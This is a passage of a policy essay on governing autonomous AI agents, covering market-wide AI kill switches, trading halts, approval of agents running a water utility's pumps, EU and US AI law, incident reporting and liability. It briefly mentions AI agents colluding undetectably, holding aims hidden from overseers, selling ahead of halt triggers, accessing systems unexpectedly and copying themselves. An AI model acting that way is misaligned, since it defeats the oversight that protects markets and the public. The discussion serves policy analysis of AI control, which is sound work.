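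Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton University considers the problem less familiar. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a working outline for a central bankers' conference in August, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may be unable to express an AI agent's decision rule in human concepts. A bank that suspects a trader can ask what the trader was thinking and judge the answer, but he argues that a mismatch of aims with an AI agent could be undetectable.

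Hall's approach seems sufficient for the order limits. Software can block a £10 million order without understanding why the agent sent it, and such a limit would have stopped Knight's orders too. Brunnermeier's objection is stronger for collusion, because each order looks normal and the evidence of wrongdoing would normally include messages or intentions. Accountability doesn't solve that problem, because a head of trading may be held responsible for an agent's collusion without having had any way to notice it.

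### Breeden's case for a market-wide switch

Sarah Breeden went further than Hall in her June 2026 speech. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she argued that this could change fast because AI capabilities are improving quickly, and that herding by agents could then amplify a crisis. She therefore thinks regulators should ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

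She raised market-wide kill switches as one of several possibilities to explore in the Bank's simulations. These switches would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She did not propose a design or say the Bank had decided to introduce the switches.

Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically be involved in every action an agent takes. If an agent sends 600 orders an hour, for example, a reviewer has six seconds for each, much less than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took. People can instead set the agent's limits, watch its total position and decide when to stop it, which is roughly the role RTS 6 already gives them.

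Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch in a September speech (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Reuters reported that the speech signalled a possible shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026). Most of the firms at the Bank's earlier meetings saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

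A kill switch could work at several levels. A firm can stop its own agent, and exchanges in the EU must be able to cancel all of one member's orders. A kill switch for all AI agents in a market would need a way to recognise their orders. EU exchanges already receive a code for the algorithm behind each order, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a language model or a simple rule, so regulators would have to require that information too.

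*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests cutting agents off from payment networks, registering the accounts they control and capping their spending. Cutting off an agent's payments could stop it from making unauthorised ones. It would be a poor way to stop a market crash, because payment usually follows a trade by a day or more, and blocking it would leave the other side of each trade unpaid.

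### Would a halt make things worse?

Some sellers cannot choose when to sell. A fund that owes a lender £5 million by the end of the day can wait out a 15-minute halt, but an all-day halt may force it to default or to sell something else, which spreads the selling to another market. This is a strong objection only to long halts. During a long halt, the authorities could let lenders delay their demands, or hold an auction to match sellers with any remaining buyers.

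A halt can also drive away buyers. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Many of the funds held shares that had stopped trading, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and some dealers withdrew from the market. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

A switch that stops only AI agents would have a similar problem, because some of the agents may be buyers. AI agents do most of the selling in the first case below, and people do most of it in the second.

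| | AI agents sell | People sell | AI agents buy | People buy | Unmet selling before the switch | Unmet selling after the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents cause the fall | £60 million | £10 million | £25 million | £15 million | £30 million | None |
| People cause the fall | £20 million | £40 million | £25 million | £15 million | £20 million | £25 million |

The switch solves the problem in the first case and makes it worse in the second, so its operator needs to know who is selling. The operator can't tell this from a falling price alone. It may be better to block only the agents' sales and let them keep buying, although this would also stop funds from selling when their agents have a good reason to.

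A trading halt can also cause a rush to sell before it takes effect, known as the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after it reopened. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening. The narrow gap between the two thresholds probably made the rush worse, since anyone still holding shares after the first halt had very little time to sell.

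Trading halts went better in the United States. In March 2020, a 7% fall stopped trading on four days, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. Nobody can know what would have happened without the halts, but they did not set off a collapse like China's. The US thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart, which leaves traders more time after reopening before another halt.

AI agents might make a rush to sell more likely, because an agent can calculate how close a threshold is and sell just before its competitors. A regulator could set an AI-only switch to trigger on signs of a fault, such as thousands of repeated orders, instead of at a published price. Agents would find it harder to sell ahead of that trigger, but the switch would not stop a collapse in which every agent works normally. The Bank's Project Logos, which runs language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated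 market, could compare both kinds of trigger and measure how much the agents sell just before each one.

The loss of buyers is the strongest of the three objections to a switch that stops only AI agents, and it will become more serious if agents do more of the buying. Brunnermeier wants separate markets that preserve a human fallback, which would keep some buyers available when the agents stop. But people will stay in such a market only if there is enough business on ordinary days, so regulators may have to pay or require some dealers to remain.

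The exchange also needs a plan for reopening. If all 30 agents return at once with the same unsold bonds, the halt may only delay the £60 million of sales by 15 minutes. The exchange could start with an auction, then readmit the agents a few at a time once their owners have confirmed that the fault is gone.

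## Who should decide that a system may act alone?

Suppose a water utility has bought a general-purpose AI model and wants it to run a pumping station without an operator approving its commands. Four bodies could decide whether to allow this: the model's developer, the utility, the water regulator, or a new public body that licenses AI in every industry.

| Who decides | What it knows | What it can forbid | What may distort its decision |
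| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model's training, test results and past incidents, but little about the pumps | Uses that break its terms of sale | Income from every extra use, and pressure to release models before competitors do |
| Utility | Its equipment, staff and safety trip, but not how the developer trained the model | Any use at its own stations | It keeps the savings, while its neighbours bear part of the damage |
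| Water regulator | Accidents across the industry, but often little about AI | Unsafe operation by the utilities it supervises, but usually not the sale of a model | Blame for accidents but little credit for savings, and staff who hope to work for a utility later |
| AI licensing body | How many models behave in many industries, but few details of any one station | The release of a model or a type of use, if the law gives it that power | Reliance on developers for expertise, and political pressure |

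The developer may know that its model tends to trust faulty sensors, but not that a repair crew has closed a valve. It can cut off a customer that uses the model over the internet, but not one that has downloaded a copy. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless thinks managing AI's risks is the labs' job. The labs have strong financial reasons to keep selling. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and that it cannot cancel about 80% of that.

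The utility knows the station best, but it bears only part of the cost of a failure. Suppose the agent saves the utility $80,000 of electricity a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of bursting a main. A burst costs the utility $2 million and its neighbours $10 million. The utility's expected loss from bursts is $20,000 a year, which is less than the agent saves, so it approves the agent. The expected loss to the utility and its neighbours together is $120,000 a year, which is more than the saving.

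A water regulator can consider the neighbours and notice when the same fault appears at several utilities. An AI licensing body could notice it even earlier, for instance if the same model had already misread sensors in a hospital. But neither would know the station as well as the engineers who run it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the pumping station. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer (here, the utility) must monitor the system, report serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee it.

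Under EU law, a utility that buys a general model takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's if it puts the model to a high-risk use that the developer did not intend. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses whether the system complies without involving an outside body. The law therefore leaves the utility to decide whether the system may act alone, although authorities can intervene later.

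These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

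In the United States, the main AI safety laws are state laws that apply to developers. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as transparency legislation and says Anthropic helped pass it in early 2026. Such laws make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't determine whether a utility may connect a model to its pumps.

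Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the people who check AI systems. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. It would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, so a utility could still have used an uncertified model.

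The one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. The six companies that signed it committed to internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and review by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that President Trump called this "self-policing". In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. That would help the utility too, but the accord gives it no right to see the auditor's findings.

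| | Duties on the model's developer | Duties on the organisation using it | Public approval of each agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, plus risk evaluation and incident reports for the most capable models | Oversight, monitoring and incident reports for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | No, for water and energy supply |
| US state laws on frontier AI | Disclosure of safety practices | None | No |
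| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | None | No |
| UK financial rules | None, unless the developer offers a regulated service | Existing duties to customers, resilience requirements and senior managers' responsibility | No, though the firm may need authorisation |

### Uses that no approval rule covers

The EU's list of high-risk systems leaves gaps even for AI that controls pumps. An AI system is broadly a safety component if it is meant to protect people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A utility with a separate safety trip could argue that its agent only saves energy and that the trip prevents any danger. If regulators accept this, installing the trip would free the utility from the duties for high-risk systems. That may be reasonable when an independent party has tested the trip, but the utility could make the argument without such a test.

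Other uses fall outside approval rules more clearly:

- Outside the EU, a water utility will usually find no law that requires approval of an AI agent as such. Nuclear plants are an exception, since they need a licence and cannot freely change their safety systems.
- A trading firm must test and authorise its own algorithms, but no regulator approves each one.
- A person can trade their own savings with a downloaded model. The broker's automatic checks apply to the orders, but nobody assesses the agent.
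- A hospital can let an agent order syringes under its ordinary purchasing rules.
- General-purpose chatbots that give financial information without a personal recommendation are outside UK financial regulation, as the head of the FCA told members of parliament in October. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

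Not all of these gaps need filling. If a purchasing agent orders the wrong syringes, the hospital can return them, and a rule covering every such agent would take time that evaluators could better use to test pumps.

### Should regulation depend on how long an agent acts alone?

Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10²⁵ operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computation it uses after training. He would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without a person involved. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row if all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have proved to be very low risk.

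Taken literally, this would be very slow. Suppose the pump agent sends a command every five minutes and the utility wants 300 failure-free runs at each length before adding one more command. Reaching a full day, or 288 commands, would take about 119 years at one station and more than two years at 50. Osogami also allows for sequences that are similar enough to ones already known to be safe, which would shorten the process if people could agree on what counts as similar.

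A count of actions is also a poor measure of danger at a pumping station. One command can burst a main, while an agent can read sensors thousands of times without harm. Osogami assumes that developers can exclude individually harmful actions in advance, but whether a pump speed is harmful depends on which valves are closed. He is mainly concerned with agents that could cause human extinction, a case in which nobody can list every dangerous state. For the utility, the number of unsupervised commands is better as one limit in the operating envelope than as the test for approval.

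### Testing modelled on aviation

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review the results and publish its own assessment.

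A government agency could then act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Remedies could include fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first and allow it to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

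Amodei compares Anthropic's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifying an aircraft before airlines can use it. But the proposal resembles only the FAA's certification of the aircraft's design. Each airline also needs its own operating certificate, and pilots need licences. A model could pass all four tests and still run pumps badly, because the four risks they cover do not include a burst water main.

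Amodei does not propose an equivalent of the airline's certificate. For uses of AI in other industries, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important risks. His main example is medicine, where drugs already go through years of trials. The argument is weaker for a pump agent, which may not need approval.

OpenAI's blueprint from the same month would give the government less power. A federal centre would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the centre's capacity would limit how effective the requirement could be. If the centre had staff for three evaluations and five companies released models in the same month, two models could be released untested.

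### Licences for developers

Supporters of licensing want to require developers to get permission before they build or release the most capable systems. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes that a regulator funded by industry fees license frontier developers and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised self-copying. The Common Dreams article proposes requiring a licence before a frontier developer could sell shares to the public. The licence would include a power to pause training, and no supply contract could override that power.

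In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. One advantage is that a regulator could examine how a company manages all of its models. A licence would show that the developer is fit to build models, but the utility would still have to find out whether this model is fit to run its pumps.

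### Bailey's call for international testing

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, puts testing before regulation. *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reports his view that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before they address regulation. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that in November he called for countries to cooperate on testing models before and after release, and said China's involvement was especially important.

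Access to tests done elsewhere would help countries that can't test models themselves. CNA's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* reports on an August letter to the G20 in which Bailey warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. With that access, a utility in a small country could rely on tests that its own government could not afford.

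Countries can share test results without agreeing on rules, so the proposal is more achievable than a licensing treaty. However, a bad result won't stop a system from being used unless some authority can act on it, and a developer may refuse access if no law requires it. Cooperation with China looks difficult for now. Trump has said he does not want an AI safety deal with China, although his administration plans to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

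### Dividing the decision

No single body knows enough to make the whole decision, so it makes sense to divide it. A national AI body could decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell. The water regulator could decide which actions a utility may delegate and what evidence it needs. The utility would then decide whether its own station meets those conditions, and could always refuse to let the system act alone.

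The regulator should approve the operating envelope itself when a mistake could injure people or cut off their water. The utility can decide alone on actions that are reversible and would do little harm if wrong. This would prevent the utility in the earlier example from approving its agent on the grounds that its neighbours would pay for most of the damage.

If several bodies share the decision, each may assume another has done the checking. Each should therefore sign a specific statement. The developer would state which version it supplies and promise notice of changes, the utility would confirm that it has tested the trip, and the regulator would confirm that an independent evaluator has examined the whole system. If the agent burst a main, investigators could see which statement was false.

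### The FCA's plans for agentic finance

A sector regulator can begin to address AI without new legislation, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done. Its chief executive told MPs in October that it was not seeking new powers over AI for now. The practice guide it published that month creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

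In November the FCA added that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need under stress. Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent. A bank would need to know whose agent it is dealing with and what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

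The FCA is working with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework that will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions. The FCA also wants assurance of agents to be continuous and conditional, so a bank would have to keep showing that its agent is safe and could lose permission to use it if conditions changed.

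### Reporting failures and near-misses

Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its existing major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses are much more common than accidents, so a regulator can use them to spot problems early, just as the utility can use demands on the safety trip.

The regulator still has to define a near-miss. If the utility had to report every command that its filter reduced, an agent that often commanded too much speed could generate hundreds of reports a day. A better rule might require a report only when a single safeguard was left to prevent harm. The utility would then report a command that reached the safety trip, but not one that the filter stopped.

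Defining a reportable incident can take years. Khan points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had not settled the definition four years later. Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Its definition is fairly specific but covers only severe cases, such as loss of control that causes injury. A pump agent that nearly burst a main would not qualify, and the developer responsible for reporting might never hear of it.

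Fifteen days is also too long for other users of the same model to wait. If an update makes the agent misread a sensor at one station, the utility should warn the developer and other utilities within hours and send a full report later.

People may hide near-misses if reporting them leads to punishment. US aviation addressed this in 1976 by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect confidential reports. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A water regulator could set up a similar system and still punish utilities that conceal incidents.

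### Objections to prior approval

Requiring approval before an AI system may act alone delays its benefits as well as any harm. Law & Liberty published an argument that licensing AI companies in advance gives too little weight to the innovation it prevents. To explain this view's appeal, *Radical Optionality* compares calls for early AI rules to the heavy regulation of nuclear power, which may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution from other energy sources.

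If the agent saves the utility $80,000 a year at each of 50 stations, a six-month review costs $2 million in lost savings. A burst main does $12 million of damage in total, so the review is worthwhile if it has more than a one in six chance of preventing one. The same review would be a waste for an agent that could do little damage. The utility can reduce the lost savings by letting the agent work with an operator's approval during the review.

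Approval also costs small companies a larger share of their income. For a start-up earning $3 million, even the cheapest audit level described earlier would cost at least a tenth of its income. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the start-up, but Khan warns that such requirements can act as a tollbooth when a company grows into the frontier group. Public funding for evaluations would lower that barrier. For small utilities, a regulator could approve a standard pump agent once and then check only its installation at each station.

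There may not be enough evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet. Khan suggests that government staff could do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier companies. But this does not address the many organisations that use those companies' models. If 500 water utilities applied in one year and a team needed a month for each, the regulator would need 42 teams. Standard designs and exemptions for reversible actions would reduce this number, but some utilities would still have to wait.

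Regulators may use AI to do more with the same staff. The FCA is building AI tools to help it supervise 60,000 legal and accounting firms, according to The National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Such tools could sort incident reports, but if a regulator let an AI model approve agents, somebody would need to evaluate that model too.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a serious objection to the aviation model. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A new AI agency would depend even more on companies for expertise, and Khan notes that a body that keeps updating its standards is continually open to industry influence.

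Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones to developers, so that a company can't choose the most lenient. Public hearings on rule changes and limits on staff moving between the AI agency and the companies it regulates would also help. None of this removes the risk that developers will capture the agency, which is one reason to keep some authority with the water regulator. Then, even if a captured agency approved a bad model, the water regulator would still decide whether that model may run the pumps.

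Rules also become outdated quickly. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations may miss a model that becomes dangerous with less training, so Anthropic wants an annual review and perhaps a later switch to thresholds based on capability. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), argues that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. Guidance is quicker to change than binding rules, but it gives companies less certainty and is harder to enforce.

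How fast a rule ages depends on what it regulates. A list of dangerous models could be out of date within months, while a rule that pressure must stay below 10 bar, enforced by an automatic shutdown the agent can't alter, could remain useful through many generations of models. Regulators can therefore put physical limits into binding rules and leave most of the frequent changes to guidance on testing models.

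### What liability and insurance can cover

Some people would rather make companies pay for harm than make them ask permission. If the law made the utility pay for all $12 million of damage, its expected cost would be $120,000 a year, and it would no longer want an agent that saves $80,000. It would also have a reason to make the agent safer, since cutting the chance of a burst to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the expected cost to $12,000.

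This works only if the utility can pay. If it has $5 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that in a burst, so its expected loss is at most $50,000 and it would still use the agent. Compulsory insurance solves this problem because the insurer charges for the full $12 million and can demand a tested safety trip before offering cover.

Liability also requires somebody to prove what caused the damage. The utility may blame the developer's update, while the developer blames a frozen sensor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to claim against software makers. But it does not let the utility claim for its own lost business, and a contract may limit what the utility can recover from the developer.

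People also disagree about whether approval should protect companies from lawsuits. The early version of SB 813 offered this protection to encourage developers to seek certification. Anthropic's proposal would give no immunity for complying with the rules. Withholding immunity seems better for a young field, because evaluators will miss some faults, and if companies were immune, people flooded by a burst main would have to pay for the damage themselves.

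Insurers can cover many separate accidents more easily than one shared fault. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 stations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $12 million claim in a year. It expects one claim a year. If all the stations use the same model and one update fails everywhere, the insurer faces $12 billion in claims at once. An insurer that fears this will limit its cover or refuse to offer it.

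A compensation fund can spread larger losses. US nuclear operators, for example, must insure each site and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The Common Dreams article calls for similar funds for frontier AI, as well as personal liability for executives who certify a model as safe without due care. Such liability would make them more careful, but it could also lead them to avoid useful systems or hide bad news.

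If an agent can control the chemicals that make water safe to drink, the utility should need the regulator's approval before letting it act alone. Compensation can cover repairs to a flooded street, but it can't bring back people killed by contaminated water. The threat of having to pay also has little effect on a company that the accident would bankrupt anyway. Insurance may be enough, however, if the agent can only waste electricity.
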